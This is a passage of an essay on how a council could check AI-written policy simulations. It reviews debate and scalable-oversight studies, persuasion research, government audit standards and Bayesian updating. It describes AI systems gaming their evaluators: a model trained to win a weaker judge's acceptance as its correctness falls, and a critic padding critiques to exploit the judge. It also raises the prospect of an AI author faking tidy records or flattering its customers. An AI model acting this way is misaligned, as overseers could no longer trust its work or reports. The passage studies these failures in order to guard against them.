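The researchers also made the systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made language-model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, whose wrong arguments improved more than its right ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that somebody deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in the single-adviser situation. A council with one forecast from one author is in the same situation.

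The judges in this experiment lacked information, not ability, and the quotation checker gave them some facts they could be sure of. A checker like this can't verify predictions about what would happen if the county had vouchers, because there is no text from that future to check them against.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested language models of different strengths as judges on nine tasks. In some tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was worse at mathematics, science or logic. Judges did better on every task with a debate than with a single adviser. But when the judge already had all the information, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better alone.

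In a more realistic comparison, the adviser argued for the answer it had picked. Judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide that trade. On the text questions without a hidden article, the adviser picked the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is right in 84 cases out of 100 and accepts all 16 errors. Suppose a second judge, after a debate, accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. She is also right about 84 times, but she accepts only eight errors and rejects about eight right answers. A council would prefer the second judge if adopting a harmful policy is worse than passing up a good one.

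### Debate with newer systems

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The share of people who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

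The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the judges may still have ended up no more accurate than chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten points around the final 57.6%, and guessing between two answers would average 50%. Since the judges started below 50%, some of the improvement could also have come from people who were guessing and guessed again.

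Confidence and voting were more useful. When the researchers pooled judgments from people who had read debates and kept only those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but this excluded nearly three-quarters of the judgments. Groups reached 65.3% accuracy when members voted and the researchers gave confident votes more weight, but discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

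Results with AI judges varied widely. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges, instructed some members to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, and let them discuss each debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven drawn from several different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In these panels, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority, and judges with the right answer abandoned it about twice as often as those with a wrong one (16.5% compared with 8.6%). The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it's unclear whether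 the models or the personas made the difference.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain some of the uneven results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

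Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is sensible. If a critic objects that the voucher model holds rents fixed, the council can have someone check the program. If the critic adds that landlords would raise rents by 60 a month, the council needs evidence about landlords to check the claim. Without it, the council must again choose which system to believe.

Instead of debating, the advisers can try to settle their differences. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but slightly worsened the results of two stronger judges. It would not correct a mistake that both advisers share, because they would have no disagreement to settle.

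### Training an author to satisfy its judge

These experiments used models as their developers had released them, but an AI author might be trained with a reward each time an evaluator accepts its work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of training on mathematics problems, rewarding a language model for solutions that a weaker model accepted. As training continued, the weaker model accepted more of the solutions, while the share that were correct peaked and then fell. The researchers could see this because they had the answers, but a council that relied on its own growing satisfaction would have thought the author was improving.

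Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, largely prevented the decline. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But this worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. So the critic, too, had learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to notice and correct this.

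### What being convinced is worth

People are similarly swayed by quantity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled humans try to change people's views on British policy questions in typed conversations of about 14 minutes. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a scale of 0 to 100. Letting the debaters practise against the AI didn't significantly improve their results.

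In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

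When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A council that votes on the evening of the presentation would decide before most of the effect wore off.

Suppose an ordinary consultant would convince the council of 80% of correct forecasts and 20% of wrong ones. If the council starts at even odds and finds itself convinced, it should put the probability that the forecast is correct at

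$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2} = 80\%.$$

Now suppose a far more persuasive author would convince the council of 95% of its correct forecasts and 90% of its wrong ones. The probability is then

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

The council feels at least as sure as before but has learned almost nothing, since it would very probably have felt the same about a wrong forecast. Greater persuasive skill makes a listener's conviction weaker evidence that a claim is true, unless the skill helps true claims more than false ones. It did so in Khan and colleagues' debates but not with their single adviser.

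Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show that AI systems could persuade people of false forecasts this easily. Most of their questions were matters of opinion, and the participants were survey volunteers with nothing at stake. Councillors who had to defend a housing budget might ask harder questions.

### Expert reviewers

A council could hire people who know the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both attempts because neither had made substantial progress on its question.

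So experts can recognize when work runs properly but doesn't answer the question. This is encouraging for the council, because a simulation can have the same fault. But two papers are a tiny sample, and these reviewers were unusually well prepared. They had spent months on the questions they were grading, whereas nobody has worked out what vouchers would do in the county. The agents were also worse at this kind of research than the reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would catch the mistakes of an author who was better at it than they are.

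### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can check a proof by an author cleverer than they are if the theorem and proof are written in a formal language such as Lean. A fairly small program then confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms, whether or not the author is honest or any human could have found the proof. Readers mainly have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what the author claims, which is far less work than following the proof.

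Part of a policy forecast can be checked the same way. Anyone with the code, data and random seed can rerun a simulation and confirm that it produces the reported figures, and if the model is simple enough, Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean would accept a proof that households that claim the cash transfer gain 100 if rents stay the same, and also a proof that they gain 40 if landlords raise rents by 60. Neither proof shows whether landlords will raise rents, so the council still has to find that out.

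Mathematicians rarely face this problem because they can choose their axioms. A forecaster's assumptions have to be at least roughly true of the county, and a proof can't show that they are.

### Rules written by a language model

An AI author can at least write down its assumptions for people to read. In *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026), a language model helps write a simulation but does not play the people in it. Given a description of the problem, the model proposes variables and rules of behaviour, drafts the program and suggests tests. Researchers can change or reject any of this before the simulation runs, and the agents then follow fixed rules that anyone can read.

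Tang and Törnberg tried this on segregation. They told the model that people prefer neighbours like themselves, and it came up with a rule much like Schelling's but with an extra term. Let $c$ be the share of an agent's neighbours who are of its own type and $v$ the share of neighbouring squares that are empty. The agent calculates

$$s = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)v$$

and moves if $s$ is below its preference for a uniform neighbourhood, $h$. The simulated city separated into blocks, as Schelling's does. Tang and Törnberg say the extra term brings a hidden assumption into the open without altering the core mechanism.

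A simple calculation suggests otherwise. If the two terms count equally ($\alpha = 0.5$), an agent surrounded by eight neighbours of its own type has $c = 1$ and $v = 0$, so $s = 0.5$. With a preference of 0.6, it moves away although it already has the most uniform neighbourhood possible. An agent with seven empty squares around it and one neighbour of the other type has $s \approx 0.44$. With a preference of 0.3, it stays, whereas in Schelling's model it would leave. Empty squares make these agents more content, but real families may well see empty houses as a reason to leave.

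This is a good argument for readable rules, because anyone can find the oddity by working through the rule on paper. Nobody could do that with the simulated nurse, whose choices come straight from a language model. But the rule was just as readable before anyone noticed the problem, and the familiar pattern of red and blue blocks didn't reveal it.

Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the language model may have remembered Schelling's work from its training data, so they tried a less standard case, in which people who think they hold a minority opinion fall silent. The model wrote a rule that compares each agent's perceived support with its fear of isolation. In the simulation, about 80% of the people in the minority stopped speaking, and showing everyone more minority opinions closed the gap between the two groups. The rule is easy to follow and sounds sensible. Tang and Törnberg did not compare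 the results with the behaviour of real users, so a social media company would have no evidence that the remedy works outside the simulation.

Reading the program also gets harder as its author gets more capable. A person can examine one rule in an afternoon, but a simulation of a county might have thousands. Each may be reasonable by itself, yet Schelling's grid shows that even one rule can produce a surprising overall result. The council would find it even harder to notice something the author left out, such as the landlords, because no line in the program mentions it.

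## Rules for using simulations in decisions

A council that can't judge a simulation from its code can still set rules for building it, checking it and reporting its results. Governments and engineers already have such rules, usually because someone relied too heavily on a model in the past.

### Who checks a government model

In 2012 the British government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after it found mistakes in its officials' calculations. A review by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then head of the Treasury, led to a guide on checking analysis. The latest edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). "AQuA" is short for "analytical quality assurance".

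The guide defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and decides whether to accept it. An analyst carries it out and tests it. An assurer reviews those tests and runs more if necessary. An approver decides whether the checking was adequate. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. Analysts should check more when a method is new or when a decision rests on a single analysis. They also keep a log of who made each assumption, why, who approved it and how much it affects the result. If the log for the cash-transfer model included "rents stay fixed", someone would have to work out how the result would change if rents rose.

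The guide treats most AI models as black boxes. It advises officials to discuss first whether such a model suits the problem, and then to rely more heavily on the design of the analysis and on experts who examine the outputs. A department that buys a model from a company remains accountable for it, but the company may supply the analyst, the assurer and the approver. A start-up could therefore check its own simulation, provided the checker was not the employee who built it, and everyone involved would still work for the firm that wants the sale.

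According to the Government Analysis Function, the energy department trains its checkers on a model with mistakes deliberately planted in it. A council could also plant mistakes to measure how well its reviewers find them. Suppose the voucher simulation contains 10 planted mistakes, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 genuine ones. If they also find 60% of the genuine mistakes, there were about 20, and about eight remain. This estimate is too low if the genuine mistakes are harder to find, which is likely when the simulation's author is more capable than the person who planted the others.

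### NASA's scores

NASA developed its rules after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers assessed the damage partly with a program called Crater. According to the accident's investigators, the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test Crater. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires anyone who uses a model outside the range in which it was validated to attach a warning that explains how far outside that range they used it and how this could affect the results.

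The standard suggests rating each model from 1 to 5 on its influence over a decision and on the harm a wrong decision could do. Influence is highest when there is no other model and no data from the real system or a similar one. In that case, even moderate potential harm makes the model a clear candidate for all 43 of the standard's requirements. This would apply to a council whose only evidence about vouchers is one simulation.

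Assessors then score five aspects of the model's development and six of its use, normally from 0 to 4. The validation levels show that a simulation of an untried policy can earn only a low score. NASA designed the levels with spacecraft in mind, so the examples in the last column are only analogies.

| Level | What NASA requires | A possible equivalent for vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the evidence is insufficient | The author vouches for the model |
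| 1 | The concept fits the problem and compares well with available evidence | Housing experts find the assumptions sensible |
| 2 | Key outputs match data from a sufficiently similar system | The model reproduces another county's scheme |
| 3 | Key outputs match the real system in a representative environment | The model predicts a local pilot |
| 4 | All outputs match the real system over its full range of operation | The model predicts the full scheme in good years and bad |

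NASA leaves each project to set its own minimum level, and the report to decision-makers must show any shortfall. The report must also include the uncertainty in the results or a statement that nobody has estimated it, the known defects, the qualifications of the people involved, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. NASA recommends including dissenting technical opinions too.

Assessors should not combine the scores, because a respectable average can hide a lack of validation. A simulation with four scores of 4 and a 0 for validation would average 3.2, even though nobody has compared it with reality.

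Half of NASA's ten centres opposed the proposed standard in 2008. In slides about the first version, NASA (2010) stressed that its scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale measures how rigorously people worked, on the premise that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust. That premise is weaker for an AI author, which could produce immaculate records for a bad model with almost no effort. Scores that depend on data from the real system are harder to earn this way.

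### Auditing the question and the sponsor

A model can meet both standards and still be built around a question that suits whoever paid for it. Saltelli (2022) describes sensitivity auditing as an extension of sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs to the whole process that produces the evidence. An earlier paper by Saltelli and three colleagues, *What do I make of your latinorum?*, sets out seven rules for it.

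The auditor asks whether an author is using mathematics to impress readers who can't follow it, and who would benefit from the model's answer. She also looks for unstated assumptions and for signs that somebody has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a purpose. Under the rules, authors should be open about the model, look for the assumptions that most affect its results before critics do, and vary all the uncertain assumptions together. They should also check that the model addresses the right question and that its calculations are correct.

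Suppose a county pays 1,000 poor tenants 100 a month each. Landlords then raise the recipients' rents by 60 and the rents of 2,000 other tenants, who get no payment, by 20. A simulation that predicts a gain of 40 for each recipient is correct, but the other tenants' losses equal the recipients' total gain of 40,000, so landlords end up with the entire 100,000. Varying the inputs wouldn't reveal this if the author measured only the recipients' outcomes, and a landlords' association that sponsored the study would have good reason to prefer that measure.

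*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* says that users can generally judge only whether a model seems plausible and trustworthy, while its developers can verify and validate it. Questions about sponsors and outcome measures help narrow this gap because councillors can ask them without reading any code. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, in *Sensitivity auditing*, present the method as a practical checklist. The checklist has no pass mark, though, and people who dislike a forecast can always object to the choice of question. A model paid for by a landlords' association deserves closer scrutiny because of the sponsor's interest, but it may still be correct.

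### Several teams, one set of scenarios

A council can depend less on any one team's model by giving several teams the same question. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, an American project, began doing this in December 2020. In each round the organisers specified usually four scenarios, such as an early or late booster campaign, each with or without a new variant. Each team used its own model to project infections, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead, and the organisers combined the results.

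In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Emily Howerton and colleagues compared 14 rounds of COVID-19 projections with what happened. The scenarios' assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made them wrong. While the assumptions held, a projection that combined the models was consistently more reliable than any single model.

Some of this advantage is simple arithmetic. If $F_1, \dots, F_N$ are the teams' forecasts, $\bar F$ is their average and $A$ is what happens, then

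$$(\bar F - A)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(F_i - A)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(F_i - \bar F)^2.$$

When several teams forecast the same outcome, the squared error of their average forecast equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three teams forecast 80, 100 and 150 deaths, and 120 people die. Their squared errors average 967, but their average forecast of 110 has a squared error of only 100. Combining forecasts helps much less when the teams share a mistake, such as assuming that rents stay fixed, because averaging can't remove an error they all make.

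How the organisers combine the forecasts also matters. Suppose one team expects 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and another expects 4,000 to 5,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 2,500 to 3,500, which neither team considers likely. Howerton and colleagues instead averaged the teams' probabilities. Here, that method would give each range half the weight, so readers could see the disagreement.

The comparison is less informative about policies. At most one scenario in each round can come true, so the hub's record can't show whether the teams correctly predicted the difference between an early and a late booster campaign.

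### Conditions for simulating people

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose rules specifically for LLM-agent simulations. They worry about accurate models as well as inaccurate ones, because a good simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services but could also help a hostile government plan deportations.

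Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Discrimination shaped the historical data on these groups, so a model that fits the data may make the effects of that discrimination look like natural behaviour. Once a simulation enters the official record, later modellers may calibrate their models to it. Luo and colleagues want authors to check these simulations against what members of the group report about their own lives. Where that is impossible, the simulation should leave the group out, and the policy record should state the omission prominently.

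The second precondition is that the people being simulated take part. They should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model, then receive the results in plain language with a formal chance to contest them. Tenants could have told whoever built the voucher model how long the application form is. Experts can lose useful information by not listening, as happened when Newfoundland fishermen disputed the official cod estimates. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they count every difference between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can misjudge their own future behaviour, and tenants in a county without vouchers have no experience of living with them.

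The third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it, and people affected by the decision need a way to challenge it. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. This rule is stricter than the AQuA Book, under which a department can commission a model and appoint the people who check it.

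For the vouchers, a public audit office could choose the validator. After the author had handed over the program, the validator would pick the tests, perhaps with the TRAILS checklist. This would remove a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the validator as capable as the author.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish a report on each simulation and update it with the simulation's successes and failures in use. They expect governments to adopt these tools slowly, which leaves time to establish good habits. Nobody has yet tested whether the preconditions lead to better decisions.

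### Looking for ways a policy could fail

Edmonds and ní Aodha argue that people should expect different things from agent-based models, because too many of their assumptions are unreliable and there is no general theory of when modellers need to include habit, reputation or social norms. In 2019 they knew of no agent-based model that had predicted reliably. The Austrian model has since forecast a national economy about as well as standard methods do, but it has no comparable record of predicting the effects of policies.

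They therefore propose running a model many times to find ways a policy might go wrong. Their example is an artificial ecosystem in which plants, plant-eating fish and predators evolve on a grid. They saved one mature ecosystem and restarted it 20 times at each level of fishing, with different random numbers. The average catch was highest when boats took 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run.

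A manager who looked only at the average would therefore have chosen a fishing level that risked losing everything. Fish numbers in the model rise and fall sharply even without fishing, and heavier fishing makes a low point more likely to end in extinction. Where boats fish can matter too. At 40 fish per time step, emptying one patch after another affected the number of species differently from spreading the same catch evenly.

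Edmonds and ní Aodha don't claim that real fisheries work like this. They suggest using the failures to design early warnings, so that officials know what to measure after a policy starts and can change it in time. The council, for example, might track the rents of tenants without vouchers.

Twenty runs can miss a rare failure. If a collapse happens in 5% of runs, the chance that it happens in none of the 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Adding runs will not reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the model.

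Decision-makers still have to compare options, and a council can't choose a policy from a list of possible disasters alone. With enough imagination, modellers can find a disaster for any policy, including doing nothing. The council also couldn't tell from the list whether a failure had a 1% chance or a 30% chance. Edmonds and ní Aodha partly accept this, since they allow that statistical and other methods might supply predictions alongside their analysis.

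A council can sometimes choose between policies without a precise forecast. Suppose the figures below show how many households each policy would keep out of temporary accommodation.

| | Rents stay stable | Rents rise |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 1,000 | −200 |
| Subsidy for builders | 500 | 400 |

If $p$ is the probability that rents rise, vouchers do better on average when

$$1{,}000(1-p) - 200p > 500(1-p) + 400p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{5}{11} \approx 45\%.$$

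The council then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 45%, although it still needs reasonable estimates for the four outcomes.

### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a simulation's forecast should affect the council's belief. Let $H$ mean that a policy helps, and $E$ that the simulation predicts it will help. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

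Suppose the council starts at even odds that a policy will help, and the simulation predicts success for 80% of policies that help and 50% of those that don't. A favourable forecast multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, which raises the probability that the policy will help from 50% to about 62%. The council then runs a pilot. Pilots of this kind succeed for 80% of helpful policies and 10% of others. If the pilot's errors are independent of the simulation's, a successful pilot multiplies the odds by 8, which brings them to 12.8 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

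If the author would predict success regardless of the truth, the forecast multiplies the odds of success by 1, so the probability stays at 50%. The author could be a dishonest consultant or an AI system that has learned what its customers like to hear.

| Evidence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Author who always predicts success | 50% | 10% |
| Favourable simulation | 62% | 15% |
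| Successful pilot | 89% | 47% |
| Favourable simulation and successful pilot | 93% | 59% |

The pilot accounts for most of the change. The final probability also depends on the starting one, so a council that knows few such policies work should still have serious doubts after both results. The 93% assumes that the pilot and the simulation make independent errors. If every unhelpful policy that looked helpful in the pilot also looked helpful in the simulation, both would be wrong for 10% of unhelpful policies instead of 5%, and the probability would be 86%.

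Nobody can look up these rates for a new voucher simulation. To estimate the 50%, the council would need the simulation's forecasts for many policies that turned out not to help. The council can start a record by asking the simulation's author to forecast the pilot's result before the pilot starts. It can score that forecast whichever policy it later adopts, but it never sees the outcome of a policy it rejects.

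### What a pilot cannot reveal

A pilot may succeed because it is small, so the calculation can mislead when it treats the pilot as a test of the full policy. In the 1980s, a randomized trial in 79 Tennessee schools found that smaller classes raised pupils' test scores. The trial was too small to cause a shortage of teachers, but when California reduced class sizes across the state from 1996, schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers and hired many who were inexperienced or not fully qualified. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later found that smaller classes helped in California too, but that the inexperienced teachers offset part of the gain.

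Some effects also take decades to appear, so a two-year pilot can miss them. In 1994 the American government began Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery to poor families in five cities. Early results showed little effect on earnings. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who had moved before age 13, using vouchers restricted to low-poverty areas, earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. Those who moved as teenagers did not gain.

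The council could expand vouchers in stages, from one district to several, and watch rents at each stage before going further. It would then see some of the effects of scale while it could still stop. Slow effects would take just as long to appear, though. If a child moved at six in 1996, nobody could measure what they earned at 26 until 2016.
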